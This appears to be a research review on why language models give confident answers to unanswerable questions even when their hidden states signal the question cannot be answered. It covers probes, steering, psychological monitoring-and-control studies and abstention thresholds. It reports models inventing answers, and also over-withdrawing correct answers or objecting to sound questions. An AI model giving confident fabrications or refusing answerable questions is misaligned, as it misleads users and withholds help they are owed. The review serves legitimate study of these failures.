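# Internal signals of not knowing that language models fail to act on

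## What it means for a model not to know, and what it could do about it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions that have no answer. For example, the cotangent of −540° has no value, because cotangent is cosine divided by sine and the sine of −540° is 0. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) reports that models nevertheless give answers such as 0.

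A better response would be abstention, which means declining to answer because the model is uncertain or because no answer exists. Sometimes help-seeking is better still: asking the user a question, calling a tool such as a search engine, or handing the task to a person.

Researchers can inspect the numbers that many of these models compute while processing a question, and they often find that these numbers already distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. So "the model doesn't know" can mean either that nothing inside the model marks the question as unanswerable, or that something does and the model answers anyway. Psychologists call the two abilities involved monitoring (telling what one knows from what one doesn't) and control (using the result to choose what to do). Throughout, "know" refers to what a model's internal numbers contain and implies nothing about belief or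 experience.

### Six kinds of not knowing

A model may not know an answer because the information is missing from the text. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether models abstain, gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. Reading tests have a simpler version, where a model gets a paragraph and a question that the paragraph doesn't answer. The model can fix the problem by asking for the missing detail.

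There are also facts the model never learned. In May 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other text, so a model that hasn't seen it often enough can only guess. The paper argues that for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate of a model that has had only its initial training on text should be at least the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

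A question can also rest on a false premise. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" In the paper, a good reply points out that leopards don't have wings, and a bad one says that yes, leopards are very fast.

Ambiguous requests are easier to miss, because each reading has a good answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses the example "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", which could refer to more than one film. Adding "2006" before "film" removes the ambiguity.

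The cotangent example belongs to a different group, formally impossible questions, where the rules of mathematics or of a programming language allow no answer. Extra information can't help with these questions, as it would have in the dog owner's case. Du and Hu give a second example, in Python, `(1).startswith("1")`, which tries to check whether the number 1 begins with the character "1". Python numbers don't support that operation, so the program stops with an error, but a model answered "True".

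Finally, a model can get a well-posed question wrong. The word DEEPSEEK contains one D, but when asked to count the Ds, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Two other models from May 2025 did no better, with answers as high as 7. Nothing in the question's wording suggests that a model will get it wrong. The error depends on the particular model, and a different one may count correctly.

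That last difference affects what researchers should look for inside a model. Missing weights, unlearned birthdays, winged leopards, ambiguous films and impossible cotangents are all problems with the input, or with its fit to what the model has learned. For these, researchers should look for an *answerability signal*, meaning internal information about whether the question can be answered. For the miscounted Ds, they should look for an *error signal*, meaning internal information about whether this model's answer will be wrong.

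Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, make a similar distinction between "data uncertainty" in the question and "model uncertainty" in the solver, because the first calls for a clarifying question and the second for a tool. They asked 18 models to say which kind applied whenever they declined to answer. They scored the models using F1, which combines how many cases a model catches with how often its flags are right. On questions that need factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 at recognizing flawed questions and 29 at recognizing its own limits. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 70 and 4. These scores measure what models write, so they don't show what the models represent internally.

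These kinds overlap. Anyone with the birth certificate can answer a question about a birthday, so Ren and colleagues would file DeepSeek's failure under model uncertainty. Itai and colleagues use "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" as a question beyond the model's knowledge, but since the novel is fictional, the question could equally be classed as having a false premise. The list also omits some kinds, such as matters of opinion and questions that nobody can answer yet. Still, grouping them all as "unanswerable" would be worse. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, write that it is unclear which kinds share an internal representation, and a result about impossible arithmetic may tell us little about ambiguous film titles.

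Refusing a harmful request can look like abstaining for lack of knowledge, but it is a separate matter. A model that refuses to explain lock-picking may have all the information it needs. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), sorts the reasons for abstaining into the query, the model and human values, and puts refusals of harmful requests under human values.

### From question to answer

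A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*. Qwen3-4B, a small model that Itai and colleagues studied, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token question produces 360 hidden states, or about 920,000 numbers.

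Researchers usually examine the hidden state at the last token of the question. This state can draw on everything before it, and the model uses it to compute the first word of its reply. Anything they find there was present before the model had written anything.

The model uses its final hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Abstentions also start with tokens, such as "Unsure" or "Unanswerable", so the choice between answering and abstaining already shows up in the scores for the first token of the response. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this choice by subtracting the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention from the highest score among all other tokens. If this margin is zero or above, the model leans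 towards answering. Across ten models, the sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

The probability a model gives its preferred answer can also measure its confidence. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models straight from their initial training are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, even though that training only taught them to predict the next token.

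Calibration is a weaker property than it seems. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. And a model that doesn't know someone's birthday can be correctly uncertain, with its probability spread almost evenly over 365 dates, and still answer with one of them.

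### Reading a hidden state, and changing it

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers instead of 2,560, so that each question could be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, blue if it is answerable and red if it isn't. If a straight line separates nearly all the blue points from nearly all the red ones, we can usually tell whether a question is answerable by checking which side of the line it falls on. A *linear probe* is a small program that looks for such a line. With 2,560 numbers, the line becomes a flat surface in 2,560 dimensions, and the probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total is above or below a cutoff.

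With 2,560 dimensions, some flat surface will almost always separate a few hundred questions into two groups, even if a coin toss decided which question went in which group. A probe's result is therefore informative only on questions it wasn't trained on. Even then, it shows that an outside observer can read the information, but not whether the model uses it.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Say a probe gives three unanswerable questions the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two answerable ones 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an unanswerable question with an answerable one, and the unanswerable one scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Researchers can grade any other score in the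 same way, which helps them check whether a superficial feature could explain a probe's success. In Du and Hu's mathematics questions, prompt length has an AUROC of 0.498, so a probe can't succeed there merely by spotting longer questions.

AUROC measures how well the scores rank the questions and does not depend on the cutoff for abstaining. If a system with the five scores above abstained only when the score passed 0.95, it would answer every question, including the unanswerable ones, and its AUROC would still be 0.83.

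A *difference-in-means direction* is a simpler tool than a trained probe. Average the hidden states of the unanswerable questions, average those of the answerable ones, and subtract:

direction = average(unanswerable) − average(answerable)

On the sheet of paper, this is an arrow from the middle of the blue cloud to the middle of the red one. The arrow also picks up any other difference between the two sets, such as topic or style, so Itai and colleagues built pairs of questions that share a template, with *Starlight Reverie* in one and *Pride and Prejudice* in the other. They used 64 pairs for each direction.

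*Steering* adds the arrow to the model's hidden states while it writes:

new hidden state = old hidden state + *m* × direction

where *m* sets the strength and a negative *m* pushes the other way. In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B got a vague question about when "the bill" on the Pledge of Allegiance was introduced, and answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added at layer 19, the model asked which bill the user meant. Random directions had no such effect, so the change didn't come from just any disturbance. Steering of this kind shows that a direction *can* change behavior. Whether the model relies on it when nobody interferes is a further question.

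### Three explanations of a confident answer

Why, then, would a model answer 0 when no answer exists? There are three main candidates, and each would call for a different repair.

A usable signal may not exist. If nothing in the hidden states reliably separates the questions the model should decline from the rest, a probe would do little better than 0.5 on new questions, and adjusting a cutoff would not help. Kirichenko and colleagues lean towards this view when they write of models' "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty", although their evidence is about outputs. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its output is true. If so, a falsehood built from familiar associations could produce hidden states much like those for a fact. A fix would have to create the signal,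 by further training or by giving the model better information.

Alternatively, the signal may exist but not be connected to the model's decision to answer or abstain. A probe would then perform well, but the model's behavior would hardly vary with the probe's output. Du and Hu favor this explanation for impossible questions. The repair is either to train the model to abstain based on the signal or to add an outside rule triggered by the probe's output.

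The last candidate is that the model does use the signal, but with a badly placed *threshold*, the confidence level below which it abstains or asks. Where the threshold belongs depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which beats abstaining when

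*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

The model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right if *L* = 3, and should always guess if *L* = 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the vast majority of popular benchmarks give no more credit for abstaining than for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to *L* = 0. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Developers who select models by such scores would push the confidence threshold for answering towards zero, however good the model's internal signal of not knowing.

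*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports the idea that models act on their confidence. The four models it tested abstained at rates from 27% to 82%. This is consistent with models needing different levels of confidence before they answer, although weaker models also have more reason to abstain. If models do act on their confidence but with different thresholds, changing the instructions or the scoring might be enough to correct when they abstain.

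More than one of these could be true at once. A model might have no error signal for counting letters and an unconnected answerability signal for cotangents. They are also harder to tell apart than they seem. Nguyen and colleagues found that their margin between answering and abstaining ranks answerable above unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.91, depending on the model and dataset. Yet the margin still favours answering for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions. They call this a failure of control, because the parts of the model that push towards abstaining act late and too weakly. The scores alone could also be explained by a threshold in the wrong place.

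## Monitoring and control: two abilities and how to measure each

A confident wrong answer doesn't by itself show whether the model lacked a signal that it didn't know, failed to use that signal, or set its threshold for answering too low. Psychologists had the same problem with people taking memory tests, and researchers now apply the psychologists' methods to language models.

### Two levels and two flows of information

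Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide remembering into an *object level*, which learns and recalls, and a *meta level*, which holds a working model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow back down, which can start, continue or stop the object level's activity. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Someone who only speaks learns nothing about the other end, so control needs monitoring to be useful, but a system can have either one without the other.

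They also describe systems that lack one of the flows. A "spylike" mechanism, for example, has information but no control. A language model would fit that description if its hidden states marked a question as unanswerable but it answered anyway.

It is hard to tell from results alone whether monitoring or control has failed. In one study, students could spend as long as they liked on each item and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49% of the items. Perhaps they overestimated what they had learned (a monitoring failure), or perhaps they stopped before they were sure (a control failure).

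Nelson and Narens also warn against confusing the accuracy of a judgment with the threshold for acting on it. The threshold can change by itself. People who have taken marijuana give more wrong answers in recall tests but just as many right ones, which suggests they are readier to say whatever comes to mind. At high altitude on Mount Everest, people gave fewer wrong answers, again with no change in correct recall.

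### Letting people leave questions blank

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes a way to measure monitoring, control and the threshold separately. In the first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a 60-question general-knowledge test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. The second time, they could leave questions blank, and they won one shekel for each right answer. For each wrong answer, some students lost one shekel and others lost ten.

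An ordinary test doesn't record the answers people withhold. Here, in the first round, students answered every question and rated their confidence in each answer, including for questions they later left blank.

The researchers measured monitoring with gamma, a statistic that shows how well students' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gamma is 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking (without ties, it equals 2 × AUROC − 1). It averaged 0.87 for students who wrote their own answers and 0.68 for those who chose from five options.

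To measure control, they checked how well the same ratings separated the answers students gave from those they withheld. Gamma was 0.97 and 0.93. The students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified.

Each student's threshold was estimated as the confidence cutoff that best reproduced their choices about whether to answer. The rule "answer if confidence is at least this high" matched 92% of decisions. The average cutoff was 0.61 when a mistake cost one shekel and 0.84 when it cost ten.

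Withholding answers made the students more accurate on the questions they chose to answer. Students who wrote their own answers got 47% right when they had to answer every question. When they could withhold answers and faced the one-shekel penalty, 76% of the answers they gave were right, but the share of all questions they got right fell to 38%.

A second experiment, with 30 students, added deceptive questions such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. Monitoring was much less accurate on these questions, with a gamma of 0.26 against 0.90 on ordinary ones. Control barely changed, as the students still followed their confidence (0.88 against 0.95) and used similar thresholds (0.63 against 0.68). But because their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, withholding answers raised their accuracy only from 12% to 21%, compared with a rise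 from 28% to 75% on ordinary questions. The deceptive questions were also harder, but on equally hard non-deceptive questions, withholding raised accuracy from 11% to 63%.

Other statistics can serve a similar purpose. *No Special K!* (2007) uses signal detection theory to study how people decide which answers to give on the SAT, a US college admissions test. The theory describes any detector by its sensitivity and its cutoff.

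### Where the threshold belongs

The best threshold for answering depends on the penalty λ for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0, then an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*(1 + λ) − λ points on average. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when *p* > λ/(1 + λ).

The best thresholds for the Haifa students were 1/2 with the one-shekel penalty and 10/11, or about 0.91, with the ten-shekel penalty. Their actual thresholds were 0.61 and 0.84, so they rose with the higher penalty, but by less than they should have.

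Papers on language models write this rule in several ways. Kalai and colleagues propose prompts in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, so the best threshold is *t*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 0 for abstaining and, at a threshold of 0.85, adds 0.15 for a right answer and subtracts 0.85 for a wrong one. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) converts the threshold into a penalty, λ = *t*/(1 − *t*). A small rise in the threshold, from 0.9 to 0.99, therefore raises the penalty from 9 to 99.

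The formula requires calibrated probabilities, which good ranking doesn't guarantee. A model can have a high AUROC and still assign 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time. With a penalty of 3, it would give those answers when it should withhold them.

Asking for help adds a third option. Suppose asking costs *c* points and leads to a right answer with probability *q*. On average it earns *q*(1 + λ) − λ − *c*. Comparing this with the other two options gives two conditions:

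- asking beats answering alone when *p* < *q* − *c*/(1 + λ)
- asking beats abstaining when *q* > (λ + *c*)/(1 + λ)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, and a search deducts 0.2 points but leads to the right answer 95% of the time, the threshold for answering without searching rises from 0.75 to 0.90. A model with 80% confidence would earn 0.2 points on average by answering directly and 0.6 by searching first. If a search deducted more than 0.8 points, searching would be worse than abstaining, and the threshold would return to 0.75.

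The value of *q* varies from question to question. A search engine may find a public figure's birthday, but it can't find the weight of the user's dog. If *q* were constant, either asking or abstaining would always be the better choice, and a model would never need both. Because *q* varies, a model that seeks help well needs to estimate how likely help is to work, as well as how likely it is to answer correctly on its own. Even if it judges its own chances accurately, it can still ask at the wrong times because it misjudges *q*.

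### Three models and 100 questions

Imagine three models that would each get 60 of the same 100 questions right if they had to answer them all. A wrong answer costs 3 points, so the best threshold is 0.75. Models A and B have identical, well-calibrated confidence:

| Confidence | Questions | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50 | 45 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 |
| 15% | 20 | 3 |

Model A uses the best threshold, 0.75. Model B uses 0.10 and so answers everything. Model C uses 0.75, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. It has 90% confidence on 50 questions but gets only 30 of them right.

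| Model | AUROC of confidence | Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.84 | 0.75 | 50% | 90% | 30 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.10 | 100% | 60% | −60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.75 | 50% | 60% | −30 |

A and C abstain equally often, and B and C are equally accurate when they answer, so neither measure alone can distinguish all three models. Raising B's threshold to 0.75 turns it into A. Raising C's threshold only makes it answer fewer questions, and about 60% of its answers will still be right. If C's confidence were calibrated, it would be 60% for every question, and C would abstain on all of them and score 0. A researcher would need to know which of these problems a model has before deciding what to retrain. The same is true when a model learns to abstain on one task but doesn't abstain on another.

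### Twenty models asked to keep or withdraw their answers

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts Koriat and Goldsmith's design for language models. It tests 20 models on 524 questions in six tasks. In one question, the model must choose the larger of 0.000999 and 0.00100. After each answer, the model must say whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether it would bet on being right. The main score is the *withdraw delta*, the share of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores +40 percentage points.

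Cacioli describes three profiles. Eight models showed "selective sensitivity", with average deltas from +21.0 to +39.4. Five models, Qwen 80B Think and four versions of Google's Gemini, showed "blanket confidence", keeping at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. One model, DeepSeek R1, showed "blanket withdrawal". It got every question right on four of the tasks and withdrew more than 90% of its answers anyway. The other six models didn't fit any profile consistently.

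In the sixth task, models chose before answering whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. The two measures often disagreed:

| Model | Withdraw delta (points) | Answered directly in the hint task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 | 98.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6 | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 | 98.6% |
| Gemma 27B | +10.9 | 36.1% |
| Qwen 80B Think | +1.5 | at least 97% |
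| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | at least 97% |

Cacioli concludes that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers but don't regulate what they do beforehand. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation. A right answer earned full credit if the model answered directly and half credit if it took a hint, so a hint was worth taking only when the model had less than a 50% chance of being right alone. Sonnet's score of 0.91 out of 1 means it missed only about six of the 72 questions, so its best strategy was to answer nearly all of them directly.

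The profiles also depend on the task and on the cutoffs. Sonnet's delta ranged from +8.3 on one task to +93.0 on another, and moving the cutoffs by five points changes the profile of 9 or 10 of the 20 models. Cacioli describes the accuracy and monitoring rankings as largely inverted, but the correlation between accuracy and the withdraw delta is 0.16, so the two rankings are closer to unrelated.

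### What blanket confidence can mean

Cacioli interprets blanket confidence as consistent with "monitoring without control", meaning that the model has information about its errors but doesn't act on it. The evidence fits other interpretations equally well, including control without monitoring, which the same paper defines as a blanket policy that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Keeping every answer is such a policy.

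Of the imaginary models, Model A withdraws 35 of its 40 wrong answers and 15 of its 60 right ones, for a delta of +62.5. Model B has the same confidence as A but answers everything, so its delta is 0. Model C, whose confidence is uninformative, also has a delta of 0. A low delta can therefore come from a low threshold, from missing information, or from information that the model doesn't use.

A low threshold might be reasonable, because the battery's sample questions attach no reward or penalty to keeping an answer and so leave λ unspecified. A model that treats a wrong answer as no worse than a withdrawn one should keep every answer.

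*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) is a more cautious reanalysis of the same data. It screens out models whose decisions carry no information about which answers are right. A simulated respondent that kept every answer, and so did no monitoring, failed the screen for the same reason as Qwen 80B Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three Gemini models passed. Of the 16 models that passed, 14 kept right answers significantly more often than wrong ones, so at least one supposedly blanket model did too. On 37% of the questions it got right, DeepSeek R1 withdrew its answer and then bet that the answer was correct, so for that model, at least, withdrawing an answer doesn't mean having little confidence in it.

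Some failures in the battery do look like missing monitoring, as with the students who were sure about Sydney. On six trick questions, 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong but kept and bet on every answer. At least five of the eight "selective" models must be among those 17.

### Measuring one ability at a time

Researchers can look for unused monitoring by asking a model for its confidence and its decision separately. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that the penalty for a wrong answer was between 0.1 and 100 points. The models answered nearly every question, whatever the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found 11 leading models similarly unresponsive to penalties from 1 to 100.

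The models Wang and colleagues tested included Gemini 3 Flash, which is also in the battery's blanket-confidence group. On a very hard exam it was badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 89% but only roughly 40% of its answers right. Its confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Discarding its least confident answers raised the accuracy of the rest, which was 53% when averaged over every possible amount to discard. This suggests that the model had some ability to monitor its answers that its decisions didn't use, although the exam and the battery contain different questions.

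The researchers then decided for each model when it should abstain, by applying the best threshold to its stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more, this improved Gemini 3 Flash's score from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale where a wrong answer scores slightly above −1. That gain is weaker evidence of good monitoring, because even random abstention would help when penalties are so high. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is better than both results.

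Control can also mean deciding how much effort to spend on a problem. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chances of being right before and after solving problems. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the length of the models' reasoning didn't consistently follow the ratings. The researchers then wrote a program that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings to decide when to try again. Accuracy on 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. Combining four attempts at every question gave 53.7%, so the gain didn't come only from extra attempts. The program also controlled how much of its earlier attempts the model could see when it tried again, which may account for some of the difference.

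The opposite approach tests only control, by supplying the confidence. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) showed models their own earlier answer, along with the probability that it was correct and a threshold. The models then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. They only had to compare two numbers, so the task didn't require monitoring. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, 12 versions of four small open models averaged 0.037.

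In ordinary question answering, the wording of the prompt affected these models' abstention far more than the threshold did. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one point. Without it, some models declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. One model made this or an equally inconsistent choice on up to 40% of questions.

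A high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is applying a threshold. The models tested had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of just 10%, a result Moon cites from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

Neither approach fully establishes whether a model has monitoring that it doesn't use. The model writes its stated confidence, so training can shape it just as it shapes the choice to keep an answer. A model might always write "90%" while its hidden states separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that can't compare two numbers in a prompt might still respond to its own internal signal. To distinguish unused monitoring from absent monitoring, researchers need to measure hidden states as well as behavior, then test whether changing the signal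 changes the decision.

### Where the comparison with people is loose

Koriat and Goldsmith's method relies on people giving the same answer in both rounds. Their students changed only 1.1% of their answers, and the researchers excluded those. Language models often change their answers when the prompt changes, so a confidence rating for one answer may be paired with a decision about another. Moon found that the results of comparing models' confidence with their decisions depended on how such cases were handled.

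The incentives differ too. The students could win real money, whereas a model is only given a number in its prompt. If the number doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may be failing to follow an instruction rather than failing to use its confidence.

Some of the borrowed terms have also changed meaning. For Nelson and Narens, a "feeling of knowing" concerns something a person can't currently recall, and a "judgment of learning" predicts performance on a later test. Cao and colleagues use the terms for a model's confidence before and after it solves a problem. The description of the battery's hint task cites Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) as a source for "calibrated help-seeking", but that paper is about how people divide their study time. It rejects the dominant theory that people work to close the gap between what they know and what they want to know. Even in people, low confidence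 doesn't always lead to more effort, so a model that doesn't reason longer when unsure isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Koriat (1993) argues that people infer the feeling of knowing from whatever comes to mind as they try to remember, including wrong information, rather than through privileged access to an internal monitor. A model deciding whether to keep its answer can likewise reread the question and the answer, as an outside observer could.

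These experiments don't show that a language model has a separate meta level, but distinguishing monitoring from control requires only information in the hidden states and a choice that may or may not depend on it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems, lists metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive control as separate abilities.

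## Hidden states that mark a question as unanswerable

Reading tests are convenient for looking for an answerability signal because researchers can remove the answer from a passage without changing the question. If the hidden states then change in a consistent way, a linear probe can detect the change.

### Building a probe

A few hundred questions, in matched pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable, are enough to train a probe. For example, a passage might say that Madonna's Material Girl clothing line came out under the Macy's label, and the question asks which brand released it. Replacing the sentence about Macy's with one about the style of the clothes makes the question unanswerable. The matching prevents the probe from using topic or length to tell which questions are answerable.

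To collect hidden states, Kamiński and colleagues took about 600 questions, half of them unanswerable, from each of six datasets. They ran each prompt once through each of six current open models, without generating any text, and saved the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer.

They then trained probes by logistic regression, which turns a hidden state *h* into a probability:

P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

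Here *w*·*h* is the probe's weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels. It also penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize individual questions.

They split each dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then rotated until every part had served as the test. The average AUROC within a dataset was 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model.

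Two checks help rule out a spurious result. When the researchers shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, so the method doesn't produce high scores when the labels are meaningless. A classifier that saw only which words appeared in the prompt scored 0.48 on one set of matched pairs, so vocabulary alone didn't predict the labels there, though it can in datasets without matched pairs.

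### Three models that answered anyway

Looking for this signal behind a made-up answer goes back to *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, which have 11, 20 and 30 billion parameters, on three reading datasets. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that a Wikipedia paragraph seems to answer but doesn't. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, and the researchers made some unanswerable by supplying the most similar wrong paragraph from the same article. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the unanswerable ones are missing at least one.

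For each model and dataset, the researchers trained a probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last layer's hidden state just before the model produces the first token of its reply. The probes' F1 scores for identifying unanswerable questions ranged from 75.5 to 90.4 out of 100. Probes on the first layer, where the hidden state doesn't yet include information from the passage, scored below 50.

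On Natural Questions, the probes scored 85.5 to 87.3, but a rule that called every question unanswerable would score 82, because about 69% of the test questions are unanswerable. The probes beat that rule by a wider margin on SQuAD, which is evenly split between answerable and unanswerable questions. They scored 82.8 to 90.4 there, and the rule would score 67.

The researchers also compressed the hidden states to three dimensions and plotted them. Unanswerable questions that the model had answered formed a separate group, between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones that the model had declined. So even when the model made up an answer, its hidden states differed from those for answerable questions.

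More evidence came from beam search, in which a model keeps several candidate replies as it writes and outputs the most probable. Slobodkin and colleagues looked for an abstention anywhere among the candidates and, if they found one, used it in place of the top answer. With three candidates, this raised Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD from 50.1 to 65.4. It never lowered accuracy on answerable questions by more than about 8 points, so the abstentions weren't turning up for every question.

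### One extra sentence in the prompt

The plain prompt in these experiments told the model to answer the question and gave no alternative. The researchers then added a sentence such as "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'". The table gives F1 scores for Flan-UL2, first for its replies and then for a probe on its hidden states.

| Dataset | Replies, plain prompt | Replies, extra sentence | Probe, plain prompt | Probe, extra sentence |
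| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

The model's behavior changed greatly between the two prompts, while the probe did about equally well with both. A missing signal therefore can't explain why Flan-UL2 answered unanswerable questions under the plain prompt. It may have been following an instruction to answer.

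Calling every question unanswerable would have scored close to the model's 83.9 on Natural Questions, but the model still answered the answerable questions with 54.3% exact-match accuracy, up slightly from 53.1%. Across all three models and datasets, the extra sentence reduced this accuracy by an average of 7%.

Newer chat models benefit less from this kind of instruction. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tried a similar one on Llama 3 8B. With it, the model declined 57% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, up from 30%. On MuSiQue the share rose from 69% to 89%, but the model also declined so many answerable questions that its overall score fell.

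Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found a starker case with real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on false assumptions. Under a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions. When the prompt asked it to point them out, it challenged 74% of them but also objected to 57% of the sound questions, for instance by insisting that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. An instruction can make a model object more often without making it better at identifying false assumptions. The internal signal was also weaker on these questions, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78.

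### Erasing the signal

Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether a model uses the answerability signal by removing it and checking whether the model's behavior changed. They used a method that alters the hidden states as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering a chosen property. They applied it to Flan-UL2's last layer on SQuAD as the model began its reply.

After the erasure, the model's F1 for detecting unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. When an abstention in any of three candidate replies counted, F1 fell from 65.4 to 32.7, so the erasure also removed most of the hidden abstentions. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions fell too, from 87.1% to 82.0%.

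This is evidence that the model uses the erased information, but it is weakened by the choice of the last layer, whose hidden state directly determines the next token. Flan-UL2 declined some of the unanswerable questions, so the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions at that layer probably includes a signal that the model is about to write "unanswerable". Erasing that signal would reduce abstentions even if the model did not use an earlier answerability signal. Intervening in the middle layers would be more informative.

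### A direction chosen by its effect

Lavi and colleagues intervened in the middle layers, using difference-in-means directions instead of trained probes. They studied Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on the same three datasets plus RepLiQA, whose documents don't appear on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. From each dataset, they used 1,200 questions to compute directions, 800 to choose among them and 2,000 to test.

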